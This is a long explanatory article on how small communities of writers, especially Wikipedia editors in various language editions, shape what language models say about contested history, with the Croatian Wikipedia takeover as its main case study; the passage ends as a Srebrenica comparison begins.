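# How a small community of writers shapes what a language model says about history and politics in its language

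## What does it mean for a model to absorb a community's viewpoint?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn a language from whatever text in it their developers can collect. In many languages, much of that text comes from a narrow community, meaning a group of writers that is small or unlike the language's speakers as a whole. The group might be a few dozen encyclopedia editors, the staff of state news outlets, or religious translators. Such writers often have firm views about their country's past, and their neighbours often disagree.

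In 1462 Vlad III of Wallachia (Vlad the Impaler) led a night attack on the camp of the Ottoman sultan Mehmed II near Târgoviște, in what is now Romania. In *The Rashomon Wikipedia*, Creanga, Dinu and Dinu (2026) had a language model score successive versions of the Romanian and Turkish Wikipedia articles on the attack from 0 to 100 on several themes. The Turkish article scored 80 for its emphasis on Vlad's cruelty and the Romanian one 60, while the Romanian article gave more weight to his heroism. The paper also lists conflicting claims, including that the Romanian article describes the attack as a victory and the Turkish one as a failed assassination. A historian could defend either description, since Vlad's men got into the camp and the sultan survived. On a single scale of sympathy for the Romanian side, the two articles were only seven points apart in 2024, so most of the difference lies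 in what each one emphasizes.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot what happened that night, first in Turkish and then in Romanian. It might give the local account each time, or the same account in both languages, perhaps one it learned from English text. We can't tell from the articles alone which it will do.

### How a model learns from text

A language model first learns to predict words from a large body of text called the pretraining corpus. Software splits this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that the token the writer used becomes a little more likely. Formally, training lowers the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over every token xₜ in the corpus.

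That sum doesn't depend on whether a sentence is true or fair. A sentence about Vlad counts because somebody wrote it, and it counts again for every extra copy left in the corpus.

The developer decides how many copies of a text stay in the training data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole training process for a model whose data, code and intermediate versions the Allen Institute for AI has published. The developers removed duplicates, then repeated text they rated as high quality. A community's share of the training data can therefore differ from its share of the web. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by 100 billion more chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and a last stage on long documents. These stages took about 47 days for the larger of the two Olmo 3 models.

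Post-training, which follows pretraining, turns a text predictor into an assistant and sets its manner and limits. The model first imitates example dialogues, then learns to favour the better of two candidate answers, and finally receives rewards for good answers, many of which a program can check. According to the influential superficial alignment hypothesis, these steps add little knowledge and mostly teach format and style. If so, a model learns a community's account of history during pretraining or hardly learns it at all.

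Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, found a strong correlation between the political stances in open models' training text and the stances in their output. The correlation was present in most models before post-training, and it persisted afterwards. This doesn't establish that the training text caused the stances, but the timing fits the view that models acquire them mostly during pretraining.

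A model can represent information without using it correctly in its answers. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six models before and after post-training. When asked whether a German text came from a person or an AI, the models mostly answered badly, and post-training on average made them worse. Yet a simple classifier could tell the two kinds of text apart well from the models' internal states. On a different task, judging whether negated statements were true, post-training corrected answers that several of the raw models had got wrong. In both cases the information was already present, and post-training changed how the answers used it more than it changed the information itself. The paper didn't test contested history, but if the same holds there, a model could represent a community's account of a war and never give it, or start giving it after a change in post-training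 unrelated to wars.

A user who gets a slanted answer can rarely tell whether anyone intended the slant. Most developers disclose neither the data nor the aims of this stage of training, according to *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on an open Swiss model whose developers do publish the charter it is meant to follow.

### Why the language of the question matters

A fact that a model learned in English is often unavailable in some of the other languages it handles. Models tend to draw more heavily on training text in the language of the question, as Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *State media control influences large language models*, based on their own experiments and earlier work.

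In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026), Oji, Braun and colleagues tested this directly, using facts rather than opinions. They took a small model trained on English and trained it further on Persian text (continued pretraining). For one version, they first deleted every Persian sentence that named any of 437 chosen people, places and things. They then tested each version on 500 facts about those subjects, with five possible answers per fact.

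| Persian text used in training | Share of facts known in English that the model also got right in Persian |
|---|---|
| None | 27.5% |
| All of it | 59.7% |
| All but the sentences naming the subjects | 39.9% |
| All but a similar amount of unrelated text | 61.6% |

Blind guessing would score 20%, so the model could use some of its English knowledge in Persian, but not most of it, once the Persian sentences were removed. Facts tied to the Persian-speaking world transferred worst, at 25.0% compared with 41.5% for general facts, probably because their subjects are rare in English. The median subject of these facts appeared 284 times in the English corpus, compared with roughly 196,000 times for the general facts.

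That last result matters most for contested history. Little is written in English about a minor battle or a local massacre, so a model learns about it mainly from whoever wrote about it in the local language. The experiment has clear limits, though. The model had 572 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and English and Persian share no alphabet, which may make transfer between them harder than between, say, English and Croatian.

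### Wikipedia's editions and their neutrality rule

Wikipedia is the best-studied case of a few people writing a lot of training text. Johnson and Lescak (2022), in *Considerations for Multilingual Wikipedia Research*, judged that many large language models, perhaps all, had used it extensively. Wikipedia consists of more than 300 separate encyclopedias, called language editions, each written and governed by its own volunteers. Editions are organized by language rather than country, so the English, French and Arabic editions draw editors from many countries, though the Croatian and Japanese editions draw theirs largely from one.

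Almost anyone may edit Wikipedia, and most language editions don't require an account, though the Portuguese one does. Other rules vary considerably between editions, including those on what counts as a reliable source. Small editions have fewer tools for catching bad edits, and Johnson and Lescak point out that their editors are, almost by definition, a less varied group.

Some Wikipedia volunteers are administrators, usually chosen by the other editors of their language edition, who can delete pages, lock articles against editing and block accounts. These powers are meant for housekeeping, but administrators can also use them to shut people out of an argument, as a nationalist group did to its opponents on the Croatian edition. The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs the servers, leaves content to the volunteers and steps in only rarely, for legal or safety reasons.

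Wikipedia's neutral point of view rule requires articles to represent fairly, and in proportion, the significant views that reliable sources have published. In *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia*, Johnson, Liou and colleagues (2025), most of them Wikimedia Foundation staff, counted 126 editions with a written version of the rule. They stress that outsiders often misread it as a call for the middle ground. If nine reliable historians in ten describe an event as a massacre and one calls it a battle, an article that gives both descriptions equal weight breaks the rule. Where experts are really divided, editors should describe the dispute without resolving it. Editors may also use a biased source if it is reliable for the point at hand. For example, a government's statement is good evidence of that government's position.

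The rule thus covers both the tone of the writing and the weight each view gets. Tone is much easier to check. Weight depends on which sources the editors consulted, and an editor who reads only one country's historians can follow the rule in good faith and still produce that country's version of events.

### Four things a community can pass on

Researchers use "framing" to mean a writer's choice of facts, sources, words and emphasis in presenting an event. A framing can mislead even when every sentence in it is true. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) gives an example from the war in Ukraine, where Russian media stress who actually holds a piece of territory and Ukrainian media stress whose it is under international law. Both kinds of coverage could be factually accurate.

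An outright false statement is the simplest thing for a community to pass on to a model, and the easiest to catch. For example, a hypothetical article might claim that the Soviet Union sent Romania no ultimatum before taking Bessarabia, a region between the two countries, in 1940. The Soviet Union did send one, and a reader could find the error by checking any decent history of the period.

Omission is harder to see. Creanga and colleagues followed articles about Bessarabia in Romanian and Russian from 2005 to 2024. The Romanian article covered Soviet deportations throughout, while the Russian one barely mentioned them for nearly two decades and covered them only slightly in 2024. Some of that gap may come from scope, because the Romanian article is named after the region and the Russian one is about its accession to the Soviet Union. Even so, if the deportations are missing from most of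 the Russian text a model learns from, it has to rely on what it learned about them in another language, which Oji and colleagues found to be unreliable.

A community also passes on its choice of sources. For the Battle of Posada in 1330, between Wallachia and Hungary, Creanga and colleagues collected 119 citations from the Romanian, Hungarian and English articles and found only two that appeared in more than one edition. They classed 91% of the Romanian article's citations as supporting the Romanian side. This is partly because people cite books in languages they can read. A reader of the Romanian article therefore sees what looks like a consensus, supported by many footnotes.

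The last part of a viewpoint is its tone, which can be favourable or hostile. For example, one writer says that Soviet troops occupied Bessarabia, while another, describing the same event, says that they liberated it.

These four need different tests. Fact-checking will find only the false ultimatum. Software that rates the emotional charge of words will detect "liberated" but nothing about the deportations.

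### From writers to answers

Framing in a model's answer is inherited if it comes from the model's training text. To show that the framing originated in a given community, a researcher has to trace it through five links.

1. Who writes the text, and how far do they differ from the language's other speakers?
2. What do they write? Is the text itself slanted, and in which of the four ways?
3. How much of it enters training, once developers have filtered, deduplicated and repeated their data?
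4. What does the model learn from it, alongside everything else in the corpus and in other languages?
5. What does the model answer, after post-training, to a person who asks in that language?

A skewed group of writers need not produce skewed text, so the writers' views alone don't establish what a model absorbs, though people often assume they do. Hungarian editors presumably have as much national feeling about Posada as Romanian ones, yet Creanga and colleagues classed 25% of the Hungarian article's citations as pro-Hungarian and 23% as pro-Romanian. The native speakers who checked those labels may have been influenced by their own loyalties. Johnson and colleagues warn against treating an editor's opinions as proof of a biased article. In research on the English edition, slanted articles attracted editors with opposing views, and the text grew more moderate with more edits. A small edition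 may not have any editors with opposing views to moderate its articles.

A larger comparison supports this. In *Framing War Across Languages*, Xia and Gomez-Zara (2026) studied articles in 20 language editions on 2,542 battles from 158 wars since 1900. They translated the articles into English and scored each verb for how much power and initiative it gives the two sides. For example, "defeated" makes its subject look much stronger than "survived" does. The Japanese, Hebrew and Russian editions portrayed their own side as the more powerful, while the Arabic, Ukrainian and Vietnamese editions portrayed theirs as the less powerful, so the differences can't be explained simply by editors flattering their own side. Editions whose language communities had taken no part in a war gave largely similar accounts of it.

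Some of the variation between editions reflects who won the battles. Across the 20 languages, the gap in power between the two sides had a correlation of 0.95 with how often the community's own side had won. An edition whose side won most of its battles will use more winners' verbs, which is not bias. Differences between editions remained after Xia and Gomez-Zara allowed for the result of each battle, so outcomes don't explain all of the variation. Anyone who measures slant by comparing two editions has to account for differences in the events themselves.

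The later links can break too. A slanted article may be too small a part of the corpus to matter, or a larger body of text in another language may outweigh it. An answer can also be slanted without inheritance if the slant came from post-training or from retrieval, in which a chatbot fetches documents when asked a question and answers from them.

The fullest attempt so far to follow the whole chain studied newspapers rather than Wikipedia. Waight and colleagues began with articles that China's government had scripted or selected, which they call state-coordinated media. They searched for the same wording in an open training corpus, trained a small model further on the scripted articles to see how its answers changed, and compared what commercial chatbots say about China in Chinese and in English. They could not inspect the commercial models' training text, which the companies keep secret.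 Instead, they gave a model the first ten words of a distinctive official phrase and checked whether it supplied the rest.

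## Who writes the encyclopedia in each language?

Most Wikipedia editors work under pseudonyms, so nearly everything known about them comes from surveys that some of them chose to answer. In every large survey of editors since 2008, at least four in five respondents were men. Most respondents in 2011 and 2018 had been to university, and most lived in Europe or North America. The surveys contain far less information about any single language edition, and almost none about what its editors think of their country's past.

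### What the surveys found

In late 2008 the Wikimedia Foundation and the United Nations University at Maastricht placed a notice on every Wikipedia page for six days, and 179,192 readers and editors responded. The contributors among them, who numbered 43,793 by Wikipedia's own account, were 86% men and 13% women. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Wikipedia Editors Study* (2011) used a banner that only logged-in users saw, once each, so that the busiest editors wouldn't dominate the sample. The foundation's *Community Insights/2018 Report/Contributors* (2018) sampled editors with different levels of activity and weighted the answers by project.

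The most recent results come from *Community Insights*, a survey the Wikimedia Foundation ran in March and April 2024. Wiki Education, an American nonprofit that brings students and academics to Wikipedia, reported the gender figures in March 2025. Besides the men and women in the table, 5% of editors described themselves as gender diverse. Respondents could choose more than one category.

| Survey | Who answered | Men | Women |
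|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 43,793 contributors, through a notice shown to every visitor | 86% | 13% |
| 2011 | About 5,000 logged-in editors | 91% | 9% |
| 2018 | 3,734 contributors from a stratified sample | 90% | 8.8% |
| 2024 | Active editors across Wikimedia projects | 80% | 14% |

The dip and recovery in the last column may not reflect a real change, because the Wikimedia Foundation changed how it recruited respondents, and that alone can move these numbers a long way. Between 2017 and 2018 the share of respondents from the Global North jumped from 64% to 81%, and the Foundation suspected that its new sampling method was the cause. Newer answers exist, but according to the planning page for the Foundation's *Community Insights 2026*, invitations went out on 16 April 2026 and analysis had not begun in June.

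Editors surveyed in 2011 had an average age of 32, more than a quarter were 40 or older, and 61% had a degree, which contradicts the popular image of the editor as a teenager or student. Among the 2018 respondents, the median age was between 35 and 44, and 85% had some education beyond secondary school. Almost half lived in Western Europe and 0.7% in Africa. Wiki Education reports that 3% of editors in the United States are Black, compared with 14.2% of the population, and 3.2% are Hispanic, compared with 19.5%.

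The surveys are weak on individual language editions, whose figures would be the useful ones for understanding a model's view of history. The 2018 report gives the proportion of women by language group, from 5.2% for Spanish and Portuguese together to 13.6% for English. The English figure comes from 88 people, about 12 of them women. Treating them as a simple random sample gives a margin of error of about seven percentage points, so the true share could be anywhere from 6% to 21%. The groups are also too broad to provide separate figures for Persian or Croatian. Arabic is grouped with every other Middle Eastern and African language, and Japanese is grouped with Chinese.

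Outside researchers can't work out the missing figures because the Foundation doesn't release the individual answers. Commenting on Bayer's *New survey of over 100,000 Wikipedia users* (2024), a Foundation staff member explained that the demographic answers are the most sensitive part of the data. Editors' activity is public, so someone could match it with the answers to identify a person. In an edition with a few dozen regulars, age, sex and country might be enough. That's a good reason to withhold the answers, but it means the public knows least about the editions where a narrow community matters most.

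### Correcting for the people who didn't answer

People who ignore a survey notice may differ from those who click on it. In 2008, about 0.4% of Wikipedia's visitors over the six days responded. Native speakers of Russian made up 24.3% of respondents, although the Russian edition had only 2.5% of Wikipedia's readers, and the organizers could not explain the difference.

*The Wikipedia Gender Gap Revisited* (Hill and Shaw, 2013) estimates part of this self-selection. A few weeks after the 2008 web survey, pollsters telephoned a representative sample of American adults and asked whether they looked things up on Wikipedia. Women were 49% of the Wikipedia readers in the poll, but only 39.9% of the American readers who answered the web survey. Because the same notice had invited both readers and editors to take the web survey, Hill and Shaw could use the readers' response patterns to correct for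 self-selection among the editors.

They pooled the two sets of American readers and modelled the probability p that a reader with given characteristics would answer the web survey:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁·age + β₂·female + β₃·parent + …

The remaining terms cover education, marriage, immigration and student status. The coefficient for women was −0.31, so a woman's odds of responding were about 27% lower than an otherwise similar man's. Hill and Shaw then gave each editor in the survey a weight of 1/p, so an answer from someone half as likely to respond counts twice as much.

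The correction raised the estimated share of women from 17.8% to 22.7% among American editors and from 12.7% to 16.1% among all editors. It also raised the estimated share of editors with children from 14.4% to 25.3% and lowered the share who were students from 47.7% to 40.3%.

These estimates assume that the same traits make editors and readers more or less willing to respond, which the data can't test. If, for example, the women who persist as editors are unusually committed and therefore unusually willing to fill in a questionnaire, the original figure may have been too high. The worldwide estimate also assumes that people elsewhere respond as Americans do. The large number of Russian responses makes that doubtful, so the American figure is safer.

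Researchers cannot simply repeat the correction for later surveys that covered only editors. Hill and Shaw urged organizers to ask a sample of readers the same questions. The Foundation now surveys readers every December, but separately from editors, so the 14% figure for 2024 does not include this correction.

### Where the editors live

Arabic, French and Persian are spoken in many countries, and it matters which speakers write the articles about a disputed border or a revolution. Wikipedia does not show where registered editors are located. *Circadian patterns of Wikipedia editorial activity* (Yasseri, Sumi and Kertész, 2011) uses the public timestamps of edits to estimate this.

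People edit least at about six in the morning, local time, and most in the evening. If nearly all of an edition's editors live in one time zone, as with Italian or Hungarian, activity drops sharply once a day. If they live all over the world, some of them are awake at any hour and the drop is shallow. Yasseri and colleagues averaged the ten editions with the deepest drops to get a standard daily curve, S(t). They then looked for the mixture of shifted copies of that curve that best matched the activity A(t) of a more scattered edition:

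A(t) = Σ wᵢ S(t − Δτᵢ)

Each Δτᵢ is a time difference, and each weight wᵢ is the share of edits from that time zone. To keep the answers plausible, they allowed only time zones where many people speak the language.

Yasseri and colleagues estimated that only about 45% of edits to the Persian edition came from Iran, although more than 70% of native Persian speakers lived there. They suggested that this was because of the government's internet restrictions and the large number of Iranian students and scholars abroad. They also found few North Americans editing in French and few Egyptians editing in Arabic, which they attributed to differences between local speech and the standard language. Egyptian Arabic has its own edition. North America supplied only around half of the edits to the English edition.

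These findings are now old, and the method had weaknesses from the start. It can't distinguish between places that share the same time, such as Cameroon and France in winter. It also relies on people everywhere having the same daily routine, but Yasseri and colleagues themselves found that editors of several Asian editions were more active at night than average. Part of the apparent Persian diaspora could therefore be Iranians who stay up late.

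The Chinese edition shows a larger imbalance, though these figures are also old. *Cultural Anthropology through the Lens of Wikipedia* (2015) reports 51,000 edits a month from Hong Kong, 46,000 from Taiwan and 35,000 from mainland China, where the government blocked the site. Per million inhabitants, that is about 7,300, 2,000 and 27. The paper also suggests that Chinese censors may have been editing articles, but its only evidence is that communist leaders ranked as important in the Chinese edition, which ordinary readers' interests could explain just as well. If the geographical pattern still holds, a model trained on Chinese text learns from encyclopedia articles written largely by people outside the mainland and from state-coordinated news produced inside it. These sources could bias its account of the same event in opposite directions.

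### Editors who work in several languages

About half of the editors in the 2011 survey contributed to more than one language edition, and 9% contributed to four or more. English was the usual second choice. Of all respondents, 76% edited the English edition, but only 40% did most of their work there.

This is an advantage for the English edition, since a Russian and a Ukrainian may both edit the same article and argue over it. A smaller edition has less of this argument. Its editors may know what the English article contains and still write something different, and Johnson and colleagues note that changes to an article in one language often have no counterpart in the others.

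The Wikimedia Foundation concluded that Wikipedia hardly reached people who didn't know English. If so, someone who writes Hindi articles is likely to be better educated and more exposed to foreign sources than most Hindi speakers. The writers would then be a narrow group for reasons unrelated to nationalism, and they might even push articles away from the view of history most common in India. However, respondents chose whether to answer the survey, and people active in several language editions may have been more inclined to do so.

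### How few people do most of the work

Most editors do very little, so the number of editors is a poor guide to how many people shape an edition. According to Wikipedia's own statistics, about 309,000 registered users edit the English edition within a 30-day period, but only a little over 5,000, or fewer than 2%, make at least 100 edits in a month.

A standard way to express this is the share of edits made by the top contributors. Rank the editors by how many edits each made in a period, e₁ for the busiest down to eₙ for the least active. The share of the top k is then

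(e₁ + … + eₖ) / (e₁ + … + eₙ).

Suppose 30 people make 4,000 edits to a small edition in a month, and the busiest three make 1,900, 800 and 300 of them, or 75% in total. If one of those three leaves or changes their mind about a war, the edition could change noticeably, whereas the English edition would hardly change if any three people left.

The share of edits is only a rough measure of influence, because an edit may correct a comma or add a whole article. A program that fixes links can make more edits than any human, and a person with a modest share of an edition's edits may have written its entire account of a massacre. For contested history, the share of surviving text in the relevant articles would be more informative than the share of all edits.

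The most prolific editors also tend to be older than the rest and are more likely to be men. In 2011, people aged 12 to 25 made up 48% of editors with fewer than 100 lifetime edits but 29% of those with 10,000 or more. Women were less likely than men to have passed 10,000 edits, by 18% to 23%. A survey that counts every respondent equally therefore overstates how much of the text young people and women wrote. Half of the contributors in the 2018 survey agreed that if they stopped, their work wouldn't get done in a reasonable time.

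Even fewer people control the rules. Among the 2011 respondents, 15% often took part in decisions to delete articles, 6% often worked on policies and guidelines, and 3% often helped to resolve disputes. Administrators come from this inner group, and those who block their opponents, as some did on the Croatian edition, can change the content without writing much. None of the survey figures above describes administrators separately. Researchers at the Wikimedia Foundation have studied why administrators leave and what deters others from seeking the role. This matters most in small editions, where a few departures can leave one or two people in charge.

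### Editions whose writers barely spoke the language

An edition's writers sometimes don't know its language, and figures on age and gender wouldn't show this. In August 2020 the Guardian reported that an American teenager who didn't speak Scots had written a large share of the Scots edition. The teenager had started at 12, often respelling English sentences or swapping in words from a dictionary, and had become an administrator. The problem took years to become widely known, perhaps because Scots speakers also read English and had little need for the Scots articles.

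The Greenlandic edition had a similar problem on a smaller scale, as Jacob Judah described in MIT Technology Review in September 2025. Kenneth Wehr, a German who had learned Greenlandic, took charge of about 1,500 articles and concluded that people who didn't speak the language had written nearly all of them. He guessed that only one or two Greenlanders had ever contributed. A growing number of articles came from machine translation, including one that gave Canada a population of 41. Wehr deleted most of the edition and later asked Wikipedia's language committee to close it, and the committee agreed.

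In Cebuano, a language of the Philippines with some 20 million speakers, a program wrote most of the encyclopedia. Sverker Johansson, a Swedish academic, built it to turn databases of species and places into short articles. It produced millions of them, and the Cebuano edition became second only to English in number of articles. Yasseri and colleagues excluded the Volapük and Waray-Waray editions from their study partly because programs had written many of the articles.

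Each case would affect a model's account of history differently. A few lines about a beetle contain no history, so the Cebuano edition's size doesn't show that its editors have much influence over what a model learns about the past. A machine-translated article probably reflects the viewpoint of whoever wrote the original in another language, so an English or Danish framing in a model's Greenlandic answers wouldn't show that Greenlanders share it.

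### What the surveys can't show about editors' views

Surveys of editors seldom cover politics or national loyalty, though these would be better clues to how an editor would describe a massacre than age, sex or country of residence. The Wikimedia Foundation gives place of residence and languages spoken as examples of its demographic questions.

*Surveying Wikipedians* (Cruciani, Joubert and colleagues, 2023) is an exception because it covers political beliefs. The researchers used banners in eight language editions to link to a questionnaire, in which they also asked whether the edition's language was the respondent's mother tongue. About 10,700 people, including both readers and editors, gave what the researchers counted as complete answers, but only 382 did so in Ukrainian and 171 in Turkish. The researchers warn that they can't assume the sample is representative.

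Bayer plotted the unweighted answers for all eight languages together. More people placed themselves left of centre than right, though a substantial group chose the point furthest right, and 11.7% of respondents said the left-right distinction meant nothing to them. Even a perfect version of this chart would be of limited use for contested history, because two Romanians who disagree about taxes may well agree about Bessarabia, while a left-wing Romanian and a left-wing Russian may disagree about it.

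Other researchers have tried to infer editors' politics from what they edit. For *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds* (2017), researchers measured how much text each editor had added to "liberal" and "conservative" articles on the English edition, compared the result with survey answers from 118 editors, and considered the measure validated. Johnson and colleagues, reviewing this and other work, are more cautious because an editor's choice of topics correlates only weakly with stated ideology. People who detest a politician may spend a lot of time on that politician's article. Some editors declare their politics on their profile pages, but Johnson and colleagues point out that these editors differ considerably from other registered users.

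The 2011 survey suggests one way editors' views might become more uniform without anyone planning it. Almost half of the respondents had encountered editors pushing their own point of view, and 56% of those said the experience made them less likely to edit. If those who give up are mostly on the losing side of arguments, the remaining editors will agree more and more, while their age and gender figures stay the same. The survey can't show whether this happens, because people who had already left were unlikely to see the banner.

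None of these surveys measures what an edition's editors believe about national history or compares their views with those of other speakers of the language, so the surveys can't establish, for example, that Croatian editors are more nationalist than Croatians in general. Evidence that a small group has slanted an edition's coverage of history has to come from the articles and from the record of who made which edits, deletions and blocks.

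## How does a small group of editors shape the history an encyclopedia tells?

From about 2011 to 2020, a few administrators controlled the Croatian Wikipedia and used it to spread the Croatian far right's account of the twentieth century. This is the best-known case of governance capture, in which a small group takes over a self-governed project's rules and positions of authority and then excludes its opponents. Wikipedia's language editions also differ in their accounts of history without a takeover, sometimes because editors rely on the books they can read.

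### The takeover of the Croatian edition

The Croatian edition opened in February 2003, and by 2007 its founders had become much less active. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (Kharazian, Starbird and Hill, 2024) reconstructs what happened next from interviews with 15 people, including Croatian and Serbian editors, and volunteers who work across all the language editions.

A second generation of administrators took charge. For a time, one of them was practically the only active bureaucrat, Wikipedia's term for an editor who can appoint and remove administrators. Promotion came to depend on personal ties to this circle. Another administrator built a devoted following and moved discussions to private chat groups. According to a steward, an elected volunteer with powers over every edition, this administrator installed friends as administrators and two more as checkusers, who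 can see the internet addresses behind accounts to catch one person posing as several. The steward said that one of these checkusers later fabricated address data to clear the administrator of abuse.

The edition had no written policy on blocking, and its page about administrators gave no procedure for removing them. So administrators could block critics more or less as they liked. One interviewee remembered an administrator blocking an editor for pointing out the far-right bias and calling the criticism hate speech. Another said that administrators kept deleting contributions on LGBT subjects, citing technicalities of language or style. Many editors stopped contributing.

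Elections did not protect the Croatian edition from the group either. Smallbones (2021), in *Croatian Wikipedia*, an article in the Signpost, Wikipedia's volunteer-run newspaper, identifies the group's leader by the username Kubura. Kubura ran many fake accounts, about 80 by later counts, and used them to sway discussions and elections, according to The Record's *Wikimedia bans admin of Wikipedia Croatia for pushing radical right agendas*. In 2014, fewer than two dozen people made more than 100 edits a month to the Croatian edition, so even a handful of fake voters could make a difference.

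### What the administrators wrote

The Ustasha were a Croatian fascist movement that ruled the Independent State of Croatia, a Nazi puppet state, from 1941 to 1945. They murdered hundreds of thousands of Serbs, Jews, Roma and political opponents. At Jasenovac, their largest camp, they killed between 77,000 and 99,000 people, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum.

The English, German, French and Spanish editions of Wikipedia called Jasenovac a concentration and extermination camp. Between 2017 and 2020 the Croatian article called it a "collection and labor camp", in Kharazian and colleagues' translation. Administrators had earlier defended the Croatian term for a collection camp as a synonym for a concentration camp, but Osservatorio Balcani e Caucaso's *Croatian-language Wikipedia* says it is not. The historian Hrvoje Klasić, of the University of Zagreb, said in 2018 that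 prisoners at Jasenovac did perform forced labour, but that calling it only a labour camp is misleading and that Ustasha propaganda had used the same language.

The article also gave equal weight to historians' counts of the dead and the much lower figures of known Holocaust deniers. This breaks the neutral point of view rule, but the article seems fair to both sides if the reader doesn't recognize the names.

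Other articles played down Croatians' convictions for war crimes in the Yugoslav wars of the 1990s. Robert Kurelić, a historian at the University of Pula, complained in 2013 about the article on Istrian regional identity, which described that identity as a movement invented to reduce the number of Croats.

Most Croatian Wikipedia articles had nothing to do with the nationalist takeover. In a 2011 study, Kubelka and Šoštarić asked 24 experts to compare 250 randomly chosen articles with their counterparts in the national Croatian Encyclopedia. The experts rated 91% of the Wikipedia articles as neutral, against 98% for the national encyclopedia. The study came early in the takeover and covered subjects such as medicine and sport, which a nationalist has little reason to rewrite. Training data drawn from the whole edition would therefore be mostly ordinary Croatian prose, with the distortion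 concentrated in the articles most relevant to a question about the Ustasha.

### How the takeover ended

Editors had complained about the Croatian edition since about 2007. In September 2013 the newspaper *Jutarnji list* put the story on its front page, and two days later the education minister advised pupils and students to use other sources, such as the English edition. Editors from across Wikipedia debated the matter publicly that year, but the small group of editors kept control for another seven years.

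In November 2020, after another public debate, the wider community banned Kubura from every Wikimedia project. Several other administrators lost their powers in March 2021. Kharazian and colleagues give volunteers most of the credit.

The Wikimedia Foundation then published an assessment by an outside expert, a native speaker of Serbo-Croatian whose name it withheld. The expert concluded that a group of administrators had held undue control from at least 2011 to 2020 and had deliberately distorted articles to match the views of the Croatian radical right. When challenged, the group had treated established facts as matters of opinion, pointed to other people's wrongdoing, and discredited or bullied its critics.

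The expert traced part of the problem to the creation of separate Croatian, Serbian and Bosnian editions in 2002 and 2003. These are forms of a language often called Serbo-Croatian, and their speakers understand one another. Separate editions let editors sort themselves by viewpoint, so Croatian editors lost the people most likely to argue with them. The expert recommended that the Croatian community rebuild its rules, choose administrators jointly with the related editions, and consider merging with the older Serbo-Croatian edition. Jan Eissfeldt, the Foundation's head of trust and safety, admitted to Smallbones that the Foundation hadn't adequately understood the risks of separate editions.

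Editors whom Kharazian and colleagues interviewed in 2022 described a much better atmosphere. One had written an article about minority languages in Croatia that would have been "impossible" under the old administrators. Because the takeover has a known beginning and end, researchers could use it to test models trained on text from different years.

### Why the Serbian edition took a different path

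The Serbian and Bosnian editions also came from the split, so the split can't fully explain why the Croatian edition was vulnerable. Kharazian and colleagues compared the four editions to find out what else had made it so.

| Edition | Articles | Active editors per month | Reader devices per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serbian | 662,000 | 318 | 4 million |
| Croatian | 213,000 | 181 | 4 million |
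| Serbo-Croatian | 457,000 | 40 | 2 million |
| Bosnian | 90,000 | 44 | 1 million |

The monthly figures are averages since 2016. The researchers labelled the interview transcripts line by line, grouped the labels into themes, and built an explanation from those themes rather than starting with a theory to test. They checked this explanation against machine translations of the editions' discussions about governance.

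They concluded that three features together had made a takeover possible. The first was the edition's value as a target. The Croatian and Serbian editions had large audiences and communities to whom a national story appealed. The Bosnian edition had few readers, and few people called their language Serbo-Croatian. One editor described the Serbo-Croatian edition as a place for outcasts from the others.

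The second was how hard it was for newcomers to gain office. The Croatian circle promoted its friends, while a founder of the Serbian edition recalled making anyone who stayed a month an administrator and anyone who stayed two months a bureaucrat. The Serbian approach put a large and mixed group of people in charge. Another Serbian editor described the community as split about evenly between liberals and right-wingers.

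The last feature was reliance on personal relationships instead of formal rules. The Serbian edition, by contrast, had a detailed blocking policy and a procedure for removing administrators. Only people with an account at least three months old and enough recent edits could vote in its elections, which makes fake accounts less useful. Serbia also had an active Wikimedia chapter, a legal nonprofit that supports the projects. Such chapters don't usually control articles, but their public work makes a takeover more likely to be noticed.

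Serbian articles contained nationalist content, and editors fought over it. Earlier research on articles about Kosovo found frequent conflicts in both the Serbian and Croatian editions between editors who put the encyclopedia first and those who put the nation first. According to Kharazian and colleagues, the Serbian edition differed in that nationalists could add their version of events but couldn't easily remove everyone who objected.

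This explanation is plausible, but the comparison can't establish it, because the Serbian and Croatian editions differed in both openness and formal rules, and two cases can't show which mattered more. The takeover may also partly explain the missing rules, since the group had no interest in writing them. None of the researchers spoke the language fluently, and they held the interviews in English. Two former administrators said to have played key roles didn't reply to the researchers, so the account of the group's methods comes mainly from people who opposed it or worked to stop such takeovers.

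Recent events have made the contrast less clear. On 30 March 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation banned at least six administrators and highly active editors of the Serbian edition from all its projects (Bluerasberry, Bri and Oltrepier, *Six Serbian Wikipedia editors banned following controversy about political bias*, the Signpost, 2026). Three more administrators then gave up their powers, which left 10 active administrators for more than 700,000 articles. The Serbian magazine *Vreme* had criticized the edition in 2024 for revisionist articles on the Yugoslav wars. The bans may be connected with that criticism, but the Foundation has given no public reasons. An experienced Serbian editor told the Signpost that the six did not seem to be a coordinated group and included both supporters and opponents of the government. If a takeover did happen, open promotion and formal rules protected the edition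 less well than Kharazian and colleagues supposed. Even if it didn't, very few people hold the important powers in the edition.

Editors have made similar complaints about the Azerbaijani edition, describing fake accounts, abusive blocks, decisions taken in private chats and revisionist articles about the Armenian genocide. One administrator there lost the post in 2019. In 2021, the Foundation banned several administrators of the Chinese edition over what it called "infiltration concerns", and news reports accused them of promoting Beijing's views. Kharazian and colleagues also mention reports about the Japanese, Chechen and Hindi editions, but nobody has studied any of these cases as closely as the Croatian one.

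### Different histories without a takeover

In July 1995 the Bosnian Serb army captured Srebrenica, a town that Dutch peacekeepers were supposed to protect, and killed about 8,000 Bosniak men and boys. International courts have ruled that this was genocide. *Neutral or National Point of View?* (Rogers and Sendijarevic, 2012) compares the articles about the massacre in several language editions of Wikipedia.

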